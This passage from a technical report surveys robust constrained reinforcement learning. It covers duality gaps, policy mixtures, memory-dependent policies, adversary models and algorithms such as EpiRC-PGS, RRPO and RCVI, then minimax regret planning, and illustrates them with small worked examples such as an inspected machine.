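Ma and colleagues show that, for any λ, the value is highest at x = 0 or x = 1. Never requesting an inspection gives 2 − 0.1λ, and always requesting one gives 16/11 + (11/90)λ. As λ increases, the first falls and the second rises, so the upper bound is smallest where they are equal, at λ = 27/11 ≈ 2.45. The dual value is 193/110 ≈ 1.755, and the duality gap is 3/110 ≈ 0.027.

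| Policy | Request probability | Worst-case reward | Worst-case inspection time | Lagrangian at λ = 27/11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never request | 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 1.755 |
| Best stationary policy | 0.421 | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |
| Always request | 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The gap is less than 2 per cent of the reward, but the policies that maximise the Lagrangian are much further from the best stationary policy. One never has an inspection. The other guarantees more than twice the required inspection time and earns 16 per cent less reward than the best stationary policy. That stationary policy nearly minimises the Lagrangian at this multiplier. Its value and the minimum, at x ≈ 0.446, are both 1.727 to three decimal places.

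This problem is worse than the one with known dynamics. At the junction, the right multipliers left the safe mixture tied for best with other policies. Here, the best stationary policy scores lower than one of the two extremes at every multiplier, so maximising the penalised reward can't select it, whatever the penalty. Ma and colleagues caution that a positive gap doesn't rule out a primal-dual algorithm reaching the best policy, but the gap removes the usual reason to expect that it will.

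The gap arises because the worst-case reward lost per unit of guaranteed inspection time falls as inspection time increases. When requests are rare, each unit reduces the worst-case reward by about 3 units. The average loss per unit falls to 2.73 at x = 8/19, and to 2.45 if the machine always requests an inspection. A machine under inspection can't request another one, so requests have diminishing returns, especially when they succeed often. The worst-case reward is calculated assuming they do, so each extra request reduces it by less. With a known m, each unit of inspection time takes up exactly one unit of production time, so the loss per unit stays constant.

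In this example, the worst m for the reward is 0.75 whatever the policy, and the worst m for the constraint is always 0.25. Each value gives a convex set of occupancy measures, so non-convexity in those sets isn't why strong duality fails. It fails because the agent needs one number from each set, and the possible pairs form a curve that lies below the straight line between its ends.

Merging the reward and the penalty before looking for the worst model would hide the problem. At λ = 27/11, the worst-case reward and the worst-case weighted inspection time of "always request", each found separately, add up to 2.00. A planner that searched for the single m that minimises their total would get 2.32, because no single m is the worst for both.

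The robust MDP literature also uses "strong duality" for a different equality, in which the agent does equally well whether it chooses its policy before or after the adversary chooses the model. Zouitine and colleagues rely on it for rectangular sets, and *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an example where it fails because the set is not s-rectangular. The machine's uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular, so the equality holds when only its reward is considered, but that doesn't imply that a Lagrangian method will work once there is a constraint.

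### Choosing a policy by lot

Choosing a policy at random at the start of each episode closes the duality gap. Suppose the machine chooses "always request" with probability 0.45 and "never request" with probability 0.55. Its guaranteed inspection time is 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.1, as required. Its worst-case reward is 0.45 × 16/11 + 0.55 × 2 = 193/110, which equals the dual value.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, proved that this works in general, as long as some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin. They define the worst-case value of a mixture as the average of the worst-case values of its component policies. Worst-case rewards and costs are then linear in the mixing probabilities, so the possible pairs fill in the region under the straight line, and strong duality holds again. The definition is also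 cautious, because it lets the adversary choose a different worst model for each component. If the true model is the same in every episode, this can make the guarantee stronger than necessary, but never too weak.

No single stationary policy matches the mixture for both values of m, although one could if m were known. When m is 0.75, the mixture spends as much time under inspection as a stationary policy with x = 0.373. When m is 0.25, the matching policy has x = 0.421. The mixture in effect requests fewer inspections when they are easy to get, which is when they threaten the reward, even though it is chosen without knowing m.

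Ma and colleagues object that mixing policies changes the problem. The usual goal in constrained reinforcement learning is a single policy that may randomise its actions at each step, but the result of Zhang, Shi and colleagues concerns choosing at random among whole policies.

A designer may object on more practical grounds that in 55 per cent of episodes the machine is never inspected. If an episode is the working life of one machine, about 550 machines in a factory of a thousand will never be inspected. The factory average meets the requirement only because the other 450 are inspected more often than they need to be.

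Any soft constraint permits some bad episodes. The best stationary policy also leaves many machines uninspected, because requests are infrequent and often fail. But each of those machines has the required prospect of an inspection when it starts and whenever it is in production. Under the mixture, anyone who saw the draw could tell before a machine started work whether it would break the rule.

Ganguly and Ghosh make a similar point about randomising within an episode. If an agent mixes an unsafe action with a safe one to bring the average within the limit, it still violates the limit on the branch where it plays the unsafe action. They therefore consider a much stricter standard, under which the agent must stay within the limit on every trajectory the adversary can produce.

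That standard can greatly reduce the reward an agent earns. In one of their examples, the agent must collect a utility of 0.5 and can choose a gamble or a safe action. The gamble leads with equal probability to a state that gives a utility of 1 and a reward of 1, or to one that gives neither. The safe action gives a utility of 1 and no reward. On average, the gamble meets the requirement exactly and earns a reward of 0.5, but the strict standard rules it out, so the agent must take the safe action and earns no reward. For the inspected machine, no policy would meet the standard, since every request might fail.

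One compromise is to allow a lottery only over policies that each satisfy the constraint in expectation. This protects machines that would otherwise be assigned an unsafe policy, but it also removes the benefit of the lottery. The average reward of several safe policies can't exceed that of the best one, so the agent might as well use the best one every time, and the duality gap returns.

### When the current state is not enough

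In a constrained MDP with known dynamics, an agent can plan optimally without remembering how it reached its current state. The same is true of a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set and no constraints. Ganguly and Ghosh show that this is no longer true when an MDP has both constraints and uncertain dynamics.

In their example, the agent starts in a state that leads to either of two intermediate states. The first gives a reward of 1 and the second a utility of 1. Both lead to the same final state, where the agent chooses between one more unit of reward and one more unit of utility. The total utility must be at least 1. The agent's best estimate is that the two intermediate states are equally likely. However, the probability of the first may be anywhere between 1 − p̄ and p̄, where p̄ is more than 0.5.

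An agent with memory solves this easily. If it came through the first state, it already has the reward and takes the utility. If it came through the second, it already has the utility and takes the reward. It finishes with exactly 1 of each on every path, whatever the probabilities.

An agent that looks only at the current state has to use the same probability q of taking the utility in both cases. The worst case for the constraint is that the first intermediate state has probability p̄, which gives an expected utility of 1 − p̄ + q, so q must be at least p̄. The worst case for the reward is that the first state has probability 1 − p̄, which gives (1 − p̄) + (1 − q). The best guaranteed reward is therefore

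2(1 − p̄)

With p̄ = 0.75, this is 0.5, half of what the agent with a memory earns. If both intermediate states are certain to have probability 0.5, the two agents do equally well, because only the average matters and the forgetful agent's choice is right on average. When the probabilities are uncertain, the forgetful agent has to guard against opposite errors with a single q.

There is no duality gap in this example if the agent considers only the current state. Its worst-case reward and utility are both linear in q, so a Lagrangian method would find the right value for that class of policies, and a lottery between policies would not improve it. But the agent would still lose half the reward, so closing the duality gap doesn't guarantee a good policy if the planner searches too small a class.

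Memory helps the inspected machine as well. Suppose it requests inspections with probability 4/9 until the first one succeeds, and never again. Its guaranteed inspection time is still 0.1, but its worst-case reward is 1.75 instead of 1.727. If requests are likely to succeed, the machine stops making them before it has lost much production. This policy closes most of the gap without a random draw at the start of the episode.

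Grand-Clément notes that policies that depend on the full history may be hard to store and deploy. For a constraint on total utility, Ganguly and Ghosh reduce the history to one number, the utility the agent still has to collect, and add it to the state.

### An adversary that remembers

Once the agent's policy depends on the past, the designer has to decide whether the adversary's choices can too. A static adversary picks one transition model from the uncertainty set before the episode and keeps it, while a dynamic adversary can pick again at every step, after seeing the history so far.

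For stationary policies and rectangular sets, the distinction doesn't change the worst case, because the worst model for a policy that doesn't depend on the past is also independent of the past. Zouitine and colleagues attribute this result to Garud Iyengar, whose 2005 paper is one of the founding works on robust MDPs.

It does matter for policies with memory, as Ganguly and Ghosh show with another small example. The agent first goes left or right with equal probability. Going right gives a utility of 0.5, and going left gives nothing. Both paths then meet in a middle state, which leads to state X with probability p and to state Y otherwise. At X or Y, the agent can collect either a further utility of 0.5 or a reward of 1. If it went left, it takes the utility at X and the reward at Y. If it went right, it does the opposite. The required expected utility is 0.5.

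After going left, the agent's expected utility is p/2. After going right, it is 0.5 + (1 − p)/2. Because a static adversary has to use the same p on both paths, p cancels out and the average is always 0.5, so the policy satisfies the constraint exactly.

A dynamic adversary can see which way the agent went. If p can be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, the adversary chooses 0.25 after a left turn and 0.75 after a right turn. The agent then rarely reaches the state where it would collect the utility, and its average utility falls to 0.375. The constraint no longer holds, even though the policy and the uncertainty set haven't changed.

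*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises a further choice, whether the adversary also knows the agent's current action. In that paper, the adversary sees the action before choosing the distribution of the next state, so the agent can't keep its current action secret by randomising.

The right adversary depends on why the dynamics are uncertain. Zouitine and colleagues give the example of a controller that has to fly aircraft with a range of shapes and masses. The controller doesn't know an aircraft's shape, but the shape doesn't change from one second to the next, so a static adversary describes it better. Gusts of wind can change at any moment, so a dynamic adversary suits them better. A static adversary is also the better fit when an agent has had too little data to learn a fixed transition model.

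Planning against a static adversary is harder than planning against a dynamic one. The best policy may depend on the history, and Zouitine and colleagues note that finding it is NP-hard. Ganguly and Ghosh therefore plan against a dynamic adversary. A dynamic adversary can always keep the same model, so any policy that is safe against it is also safe if the true model is fixed and lies in the uncertainty set.

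The extra protection can reduce reward. If the machine's m is fixed, a run of successful requests is evidence that m is high, and the machine could then make fewer requests. Against a dynamic adversary that evidence doesn't help, because the next request may succeed with probability 0.25 however many have succeeded before.

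## Algorithms that do not rely on strong duality

A Lagrangian method can fail even when there is no duality gap. For each choice of multipliers, it has to find the policy with the best penalised value, usually by taking small gradient steps. When the dynamics are uncertain, these steps can end at a bad policy.

### Gradients that cancel out

Kitamura and colleagues show this with an example that has four states, two actions and two possible transition models, P₁ and P₂. The agent has to minimise one cost, the objective, while keeping a second cost within a budget. With a discount factor of 0.4 and a multiplier of 1, the two simplest policies compare as follows:

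| Policy | Objective, P₁ | Objective, P₂ | Constraint cost, P₁ | Constraint cost, P₂ | Sum of worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1.04 | 0.86 | 1.08 | 1.42 | 2.45 |
| Always the second action | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.76 | 1.09 | 2.51 |

For both policies, P₁ is the worst model for the objective and P₂ is the worst for the constraint. Always taking the first action gives the lower total, but an agent that starts by always taking the second won't discover this, because every small change increases the total. Making the first action slightly more likely lowers the objective but raises the constraint cost by more. In one state, the constraint cost rises by 1.09 for every 0.91 that the objective falls.

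Kitamura and colleagues prove that such traps exist for every discount factor between 0 and 1. They also prove that the multiplier in the example solves the dual problem for some budget, so finding the right multiplier doesn't remove the trap. The traps disappear when the dynamics are known, because the two costs then combine into one ordinary MDP.

A different penalty can close the duality gap, but gradient updates can still get stuck. Kitamura and colleagues describe a method by Arnob Ghosh that penalises the agent for exceeding a budget but, unlike a Lagrangian, gives no credit for staying below it. For the inspected machine in the previous section, a penalty of 3 per unit of missing inspection time is enough to close the gap. The best stationary policy then scores 1.727, compared with 1.700 for "never request" and 1.455 for "always request". But while a policy is over budget, its update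 still adds two gradients that may cancel. Ghosh's analysis assumes that some other routine can find the best penalised policy.

### Bisecting on a target value

Kitamura and colleagues' own method, EpiRC-PGS, treats the objective as one more constraint, which optimisation textbooks call the epigraph form. For a reward target y, the planner looks for the policy that minimises the largest excess:

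Δ_y(π) = max{ y − min_P J_r(π, P), max_{h,P} [ J_h(π, P) − d_h ] }

If Δ_y(π) is zero or less, the policy reaches the target and satisfies every constraint. The best safe reward is the highest target for which such a policy exists.

The inputs are the costs, the budgets and a routine for robust evaluation, which computes a policy's value under its worst model. The algorithm then has two loops:

1. Set y to the midpoint of the range that could contain the best reward.
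2. Find whichever of the target and the constraints has the largest excess, and change the policy slightly to reduce it. Repeat many times and keep the best policy.
3. If that policy's excess is zero or less, continue with the upper half of the range. Otherwise continue with the lower half.

For the inspected machine, bisection starts with a range of 0 to 2. A target of 1.5 is achievable and 1.75 is not, and after seven rounds the range narrows to between 1.719 and 1.734, which contains the best stationary policy's reward of 1.727. Maximising a Lagrangian could not select this policy at any multiplier, but bisection finds it because it never adds the reward to a penalty.

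The published theorem guaranteed a policy whose reward is within ε of the best and which exceeds no budget by more than ε, provided that every state has a nonzero probability of being the starting state. The number of robust evaluations grew as 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a finite set of models, the bound on total computation also contained the factor 1/(1 − γ)^14, which is 10^14 when γ is 0.9.

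Kitamura and colleagues withdrew this result. Gradient conflict can return when the objective exceeds its target by the same amount as a constraint exceeds its budget, as a larger version of their example shows. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in either of two copies of the four-state problem. The objective and the constraint swap roles in the second copy, and each copy has its own uncertain model. Always taking the second action gives a worst-case cost of 1.254 for both the objective and the constraint, while always taking the first gives 1.227 for both. But any small change from always taking the second action increases the sum of the two costs, so at least one of them rises above 1.254. If the target and the budget are both 1.24, the search can get stuck at always taking the second action, even though always taking the first would meet both.

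A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a target can't be met, but a successful one is still reliable, because robust evaluation confirms that the policy meets the target and the budgets. The search doesn't get stuck in this way when only the costs are uncertain.

In experiments on small random problems with five constraints, EpiRC-PGS quickly found safe policies with low objective costs. The problems included one with five possible models, one with a rectangular uncertainty set and one with known dynamics, each run with ten random seeds. A Lagrangian method failed to find a safe policy for the rectangular set, and a version that averaged the action probabilities of successive policies failed with the five models.

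This kind of averaging differs from an episode-level mixture. With the two doors from the first section, choosing at random between opening both and opening neither wins the prize half the time, while opening each independently with probability one half wins it a quarter of the time. Kitamura and colleagues point out that the two are confused in several earlier convergence proofs, including the one by Zhang, Shi and colleagues for episode-level mixtures.

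### Repairing violations first

Ma and colleagues designed RRPO, the algorithm in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, to avoid bisection. Its inputs are a starting policy, a tolerance τ and a robust evaluation routine. Each iteration does one of three things:

- If a constraint is over budget by more than τ, it changes the policy to reduce that constraint's worst-case cost.
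- If every constraint is within tolerance but the reward is more than τ below the current target, it changes the policy to raise the worst-case reward.
- If the policy passes both checks, it records the policy and makes its worst-case reward the new target.

To raise a value, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each action a in state s by e^{ηQ(s,a)/(1−γ)}, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here η is the step size, and Q(s, a) is the worst-case value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. The algorithm returns the best policy it has recorded.

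The published pseudocode doesn't change the policy after recording it. The same policy would pass the checks at every later iteration, and the search would never improve on it. The convergence proof assumes an update at every iteration, so an implementation should also take a step to increase the reward after recording the policy. CRPO, the non-robust algorithm on which RRPO is based, takes such a step whenever the constraints are satisfied.

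The guarantee depends on how much the possible models differ. Let c be the largest total variation distance between the transition probabilities that two models in the uncertainty set assign to the same state and action. (The total variation distance is the most that two distributions can disagree about the probability of any event.) Ma and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall from the best safe reward is at most

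ε + 4ℓc / (1 − γ)²

where ℓ measures how strongly a change in the transition probabilities affects how often the agent visits each state. The tolerance τ has to exceed the same extra term, so the allowed violation of each constraint also grows with the uncertainty set. The first version of the paper omitted the term, and comments from Ghosh and Kitamura during open review helped to correct it.

For the inspected machine, c and γ are both 0.5, so the extra term is 8ℓ. The total reward can't exceed 2, so the bound is useless unless ℓ is below 0.25. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the uncertainty and planning for a single nominal model should give an error of the same order. The theorem therefore doesn't show that RRPO's robust planning helps.

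Up to this extra term, RRPO needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations and 1/ε⁴ samples, so halving ε requires about 16 times as many samples. The proof also assumes that the robust evaluations are accurate and that each policy has at least some minimum probability of visiting every state under its worst model.

The evidence that robustness helps is from simulations. In a grid with a short risky path and a longer safe one, Ma and colleagues trained agents with reliable movement, then tested them with a 20 per cent chance of slipping. RRPO learned the longer path, while CRPO learned the shorter one. In the Mountain Car benchmark, where a car must climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, they increased gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003. RRPO then incurred much less cost than CRPO.

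They also compared RRPO with other robust methods on a simulated running robot with an energy limit. A robust method without constraints scored highest but broke the limit. RRPO scored higher than a robust Lagrangian method while staying within the limit. These results averaged only three runs each, and for Mountain Car they tuned the radius of the uncertainty set by hand. When the radius was too large, the policy was too cautious, and when it was too small, the policy behaved much like a non-robust one.

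### Adding the remaining budget to the state

EpiRC-PGS and RRPO both search for stationary policies. Robust constrained value iteration (RCVI), by Ganguly and Ghosh, instead plans with the remaining budget as part of the state. It works for episodes of H steps in which the total utility must be at least b. A cost limit takes the same form if the utility is defined as the negative of the cost.

The designer supplies the rewards, the utilities, the radius of the uncertainty set and a simulator that can start from any state. The algorithm works backwards from the last step:

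1. For every state and action, draw N next states from the simulator. Use them to estimate the transition probabilities, and build the uncertainty set around the estimate.
2. For every possible remaining budget, compute each action's worst-case reward and worst-case total utility, given the choices already made for later steps.
3. Choose the action probabilities with the highest worst-case reward that leave the worst-case total utility at most a small slack below b. If no choice does so, take the action with the smallest shortfall.

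Step 3 is a linear program with a single constraint, so it never needs to randomise between more than two actions. The slack allows for sampling error, and setting it to ε/2 keeps the overall violation within ε.

With an uncertainty set based on total variation distance, the number of samples required is on the order of

|S| |A| H⁵ / ε²

ignoring logarithms. For 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and an error of 1 unit, this is 1.6 billion before any constant factor. For sets based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, the bound also includes the factor 1/(ρζ)². Here ρ is the set's radius and ζ is the smallest non-zero transition probability in the nominal model. If ρ is 0.1 and ζ is 0.05, this multiplies the requirement by 40,000.

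With high probability, the resulting policy violates the expected constraint by at most ε. Its worst-case reward is also at most ε below that of the best policy that meets the requirement on every trajectory the adversary can produce. This benchmark is fairly weak, because in the gamble from the previous section such a policy earns nothing, while RCVI earns 0.5 by meeting the requirement only on average. Ganguly and Ghosh leave open whether a similar number of samples is enough to match the best policy that meets the requirement on average.

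The guarantee assumes that some policy meets the requirement on every trajectory, and the inspected machine has no such policy. The assumption is particularly strong for total variation sets, because the adversary can move the agent to any state, including states that are unreachable under the nominal model. With Kullback–Leibler sets, the adversary can use only transitions that are possible in the nominal model.

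### One worst model for the whole Lagrangian

Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, keep the multipliers but look for a single transition model that is worst for the objective and the penalties together. A designer then needs only one simulator with adjustable dynamics, instead of a separate worst-case simulation for each constraint. Their algorithm improves the policy for the current model, makes the model worse for the new policy, and adjusts the multipliers. It updates the policy by mirror descent, a gradient method that limits how far each update moves the action probabilities.

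The error provably falls in proportion to T^{−1/3}, where T measures the amount of sampling, so halving the error takes about eight times as much sampling. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies all the constraints with a margin under every model. In tests with altered dynamics, a neural-network version of the algorithm had better penalised returns than the baselines, on average and in the worst case.

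A policy can have a good penalised return and still violate a constraint. The inspected machine's production and inspection times always add up to 2. With a multiplier of 1 and a required inspection time of 0.1, every policy therefore scores 1.9 under every model, including the policy that never requests an inspection. The designer should evaluate the finished policy separately under each constraint's own worst model.

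### Using a credible set

To use any of these methods with a credible set K, the designer adds one robust constraint for each hypothesis. If several hypotheses share a cost function, only the one with the smallest budget matters. The designer should also put the costs on a common scale, because EpiRC-PGS directly compares how far each one exceeds its budget.

EpiRC-PGS and RRPO follow only one gradient at each step but evaluate every hypothesis, so their computation grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, 15 rounds of bisection and 10,000 steps per round, EpiRC-PGS needs about 150 million robust evaluations.

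If the uncertainty set is a short list of models, much of this work is unnecessary. The planner can compute the policy's occupancy measure once for each model, and the expected cost under any hypothesis is then a weighted sum. With five models, it computes five occupancy measures per step, however many hypotheses there are. With a rectangular set, each hypothesis generally requires its own worst-case calculation. Constraint generation can reduce the number of these calculations, but each round requires a new training run instead of a new linear program.

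RCVI scales much less well, because the agent has to track a separate remaining budget for each cost function. Ganguly and Ghosh analyse only one constraint. For episodes of 20 steps and an error of 1, their grid has about 2,500 budget levels, so two hypotheses would require more than 6 million combinations for every state.

### Choosing a method

If the designer knows the dynamics, the linear program from the earlier section finds the best policy and is simpler than any of these methods. If the dynamics are uncertain, an episode-level mixture closes the duality gap, but the planner still has to find a good policy for each set of multipliers, and its gradients can cancel.

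RCVI suits short episodes with one or two hypotheses and a simulator that can start from any state, especially when the right action depends on what has already happened. EpiRC-PGS is better for a larger credible set and a modest number of states. The designer should run it from several starting policies because a single search can get stuck. RRPO avoids repeated searches and works with neural networks, but its guarantee is useful only when the possible models are very similar. Mirror descent is practical for large problems with continuous states if the simulator's dynamics can be adjusted.

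None of these methods is certain to find the best safe policy in general. Checking a stationary policy is much easier than finding the best one, because robust evaluation is efficient for finite and many rectangular uncertainty sets. The designer can therefore use whichever method finds the most rewarding policy, as long as a separate evaluation confirms that the policy satisfies every hypothesis in K.

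### Allowing for the solver's tolerance

Most of these guarantees allow the policy to exceed each budget by up to ε. Kitamura and colleagues recommend giving the solver a budget of d_h − ε instead of d_h, so that a policy that exceeds the reduced budget by up to ε still satisfies the original constraint. For a minimum requirement, the designer raises the minimum by ε.

The inspected machine needs a guaranteed inspection time of 0.10. With a tolerance of 0.01, the designer would require 0.11, and the best worst-case reward would fall from 1.727 to 1.703. No stationary policy guarantees more than 0.222, so if the tolerance exceeds 0.122, no such policy meets the stricter requirement. RRPO's tolerance for this machine is at least 8ℓ, so unless ℓ is tiny, the designer can't rely on RRPO's theorem and has to evaluate the policy directly.

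The evaluation also needs a margin. If the estimate of a policy's worst-case cost may be off by as much as e, the designer should accept the policy only if that estimate is at most d_h − e for every hypothesis h. When the estimates come from simulated episodes, e has to be large enough to cover the errors for all the hypotheses at once.

A hard budget of zero can't be lowered to create a margin, since a nonnegative cost can't average less than zero. The designer should instead remove every action that breaks the rule or could lead, under any model in the uncertainty set, to a state where the agent can't avoid breaking it. The solver then chooses only among the remaining actions, so its numerical error can affect the reward but not safety under the hypotheses in K.

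## Minimax regret as an alternative to maximin

The methods described so far maximise the reward the agent can guarantee while satisfying every hypothesis in the credible set. This maximin rule is often criticised for making agents too cautious. The usual alternative, minimax regret, compares what a policy achieves with what the agent could have achieved if it had known the truth.

Let V_h(π) be the value of policy π if hypothesis h is true, and V*_h the value of the best policy for h. Here h can describe a reward function or a transition model as well as a constraint. The regret of π under h is

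Reg_h(π) = V*_h − V_h(π)

The maximum regret of π is its largest regret over the set, and the minimax regret policy minimizes this maximum.

Suppose a robot can choose between a job with a reward of 2 under either of two hypotheses and a job with a reward of 1 under the first hypothesis and 100 under the second. Maximin selects the first job, which gives up 98 under the second hypothesis to gain 1 under the first. The maximum regret is 98 for the first job and 1 for the second, so minimax regret selects the second.

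Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, argue for minimax regret when the reward function is uncertain. If every policy does badly under some hypothesis, maximin plans for that hypothesis even when the agent's choice hardly matters there. Regret counts a poor result against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same hypothesis. If a policy's maximum regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever hypothesis is true. Regan and Boutilier trace the criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies the same definition of regret to a finite list of possible MDPs.

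### When the two rules agree

For the basic problem in this report, switching to regret changes nothing. Suppose the agent knows the reward and the dynamics, and must satisfy every constraint in the credible set K. The hypotheses then disagree only about what is forbidden, so a policy earns the same reward J_r(π) under all of them. Its maximum regret is

max_h [ V*_h − J_r(π) ] = (max_h V*_h) − J_r(π)

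The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, so minimising the maximum regret is the same as maximising J_r(π), which is what maximin does. The proof works for any budgets, as long as the agent must not exceed them.

With the 99 per cent set (H0, HA, HB and HC) and a budget of 0, both rules select route D. The maximum regret is 10 − 3 = 7, because an agent that knew H0 was true would take A. With a budget of 0.2, both rules select the mixture that earns 6.0, and the maximum regret is 4.0. Maximum regret is still a useful measure of conservatism, since it is the most reward the agent could be losing by not knowing the constraint.

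Minimax regret and maximin can differ if the reward or the dynamics are also uncertain, or if the agent may violate a constraint for a penalty. An agent can also use regret to help decide what to ask before it acts.

### Uncertain rewards and the choice of benchmark

Suppose the agent keeps the 95 per cent set (H0, HA and HB) with a budget of 0, so it may use only routes C and D. Traffic now makes C worth either 2 or 6, while D is always worth 3, so maximin selects D.

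Minimising maximum regret against a fully informed agent still gives the same answer. If H0 is true, that agent takes A and earns 10, whatever the traffic on C. An option's maximum regret is therefore 10 minus its worst-case reward, and D minimises it.

The answer changes if the benchmark is the best policy that also satisfies every hypothesis in K. This policy is chosen with knowledge of the traffic but not the constraint, so it earns 6 when C is clear and 3 when C is busy. If the agent takes C with probability q, its regret is 3(1 − q) when C is clear and q when C is busy. The maximum regret is smallest when these are equal, at q = 0.75, where both are 0.75. The guaranteed reward falls from 3 to 2.25, but the agent earns 5.25 if C is clear.

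The second benchmark is usually more informative for a credible set, because the first counts reward that the agent had to give up to be safe, and this can hide avoidable losses.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds the same pattern in a problem where a planner decides whom to treat when the data leave the effect of treatment uncertain. The minimax regret rule randomises when the range of possible effects includes zero, but not when the treatment certainly helps or certainly harms. In the traffic example, the advantage of C over D lies between −1 and 3, so the agent randomises. If it had to pick one route, it would take C, which has a maximum regret of 1, compared with 3 for D.

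When the dynamics are known and the possible reward functions form a finite list, minimax regret is another linear program in the occupancy measure ρ:

minimise z  subject to  V*_k − Σ_{s,a} ρ(s, a) r_k(s, a) ≤ z  for every reward function r_k

The flow equations and the constraints in K stay the same. The planner must first compute each benchmark V*_k, which takes one more linear program per reward function.

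Minimax regret is harder to compute when the set of reward functions is infinite. Regan and Boutilier let the rewards vary within a polytope and use constraint generation. Each round adds the reward function and rival policy that give the current policy its largest regret. Finding them is a non-convex problem, because the rival's occupancy measure multiplies the unknown rewards. They solve it with a mixed-integer program that has a binary variable for every state-action pair, which is practical only for small MDPs. Letting those variables take fractional values made the search much faster, and the average error in minimax regret was well under 10 per cent.

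### Keeping a commitment in every possible model

*Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) combines regret with a constraint that must hold under every model. The agent has made a commitment to another agent, such as freeing a shared tool by a certain time. It knows that its environment is one of several MDPs, which may differ in both rewards and transitions. In each MDP, it must be in a state from a set Φ at time T with probability at least p. The agent looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret among those that meet this requirement.

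For policies that don't learn during the episode, the program has a separate occupancy measure x_k for each MDP k:

minimise z  subject to, for every k,

U*_k − Σ_{s,a} x_k(s, a) r_k(s, a) ≤ z

Σ_{s∈Φ} Σ_a x_k(s, a) ≥ p

x_k satisfies the flow equations for the transitions of MDP k

x_k(s, a) / Σ_{a′} x_k(s, a′) is the same for every k

The last line forces all the occupancy measures to come from one policy. It also makes the program non-convex, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with yes-or-no variables that pick a single action in each state. Standard solvers can handle the new program, but it is limited to deterministic policies. To use the program with a credible set, a designer would replace the second line with Σ_{s,a} x_k(s, a) c_h(s, a) ≤ d_h for every hypothesis h and every MDP k.

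The benchmark U*_k is the highest reward a policy can earn in MDP k while keeping the commitment in every MDP. Zhang and colleagues compute it by solving an ordinary constrained MDP, which is correct when the MDPs differ only in their rewards. If their transitions differ too, this method enforces the commitment in only one MDP, so it can set the benchmark too high.

Their Twin-States example has two states, A and B, and an agent that starts in A and must finish there. Moving between the states earns nothing. A familiar action earns 2 in A and 3 in B. An unfamiliar action earns 1, 3 or 5 in A and 0, 2 or 4 in B, so there are nine possible MDPs. The agent learns the reward of the unfamiliar action in a state by trying it there. The maximum regrets were:

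| Method | 3 steps | 7 steps | 13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the regret of the next step only | 5 | 9 | 21 |
| Pick the best of the nine single-MDP optimal policies | 3 | 13 | 31 |
| Minimax regret without learning | 3 | 10 | 22 |
| Minimax regret, learning for 1 or 2 steps | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Minimax regret, learning for 3 steps or more | 1 | 5 | 5 |

If the episode is long enough, the best plan is to try the unfamiliar action in A, move to B, try it there, and then use whichever action gives the highest reward. In the worst case, the unfamiliar action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. A fully informed agent would have earned 3 in B on each of those two steps, so the loss is 2 + 3 = 5. The loss doesn't grow with the length of the episode, because the agent stops experimenting once it knows the rewards.

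Randomising can reduce maximum regret further, even though every transition is certain. With only two steps, the agent has no time to profit from a visit to B, and always trying the unfamiliar action first has a maximum regret of 1. Trying it first with probability 6/7, and otherwise using the familiar action twice, lowers the maximum regret to about 0.86.

An agent that learns may want to replan, but it can't always promise the original probability of success again. Suppose it has promised to reach a state with probability 0.8, and an unlucky move leaves it where no plan is that reliable. Zhang and colleagues therefore require a new plan to be at least as likely to reach the promised state from that point as the current plan, in each remaining MDP. The current plan always meets this requirement, so replanning never breaks the overall commitment.

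They also tested a maze in which the agent didn't know how many cells were slippery. Planning to learn for longer sometimes increased the maximum regret. After the learning period, a deterministic plan can still vary with what the agent happened to observe, which gives it some of the benefits of randomising. The agent loses this benefit if the learning period is too long. When all the MDPs have the same transitions, a longer learning period never increases the maximum regret of the best policy when randomising is allowed.

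### Computing regret one step at a time

Maximin can be computed one step at a time on a rectangular uncertainty set, but minimax regret generally can't. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, looked for a way around this in problems where the agent minimises its cost on the way to a goal. For a single known model, they show that regret satisfies its own Bellman equation:

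reg(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ gap(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) reg(s′) ]

gap(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) − V*(s)

Here V* is the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal. The gap is the extra cost of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, and a policy's regret is the expected sum of its gaps.

When there are several possible models, Rigter and colleagues' algorithm lets an adversary choose the one with the largest regret at each step. This makes the adversary too powerful if the true model stays fixed, a problem Regan and Boutilier had already pointed out for rewards. Rigter and colleagues reduce the problem by making the adversary keep the same model for n steps at a time. Doubling n never increases the algorithm's upper bound on regret, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible paths over n steps.

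One test simulated choosing treatments over a week, with 15 models of how a patient might respond. Average maximum regret, scaled so that the worst method's result on each problem was 1, fell from 0.60 with n = 1 to 0.50 with n = 3, while computing time rose from 5 to 78 seconds. In another test, an underwater glider had to reach its destination without knowing its departure time, and the models came from 12 hourly forecasts of ocean currents. The new method generally had lower maximum regret than standard maximin planning.

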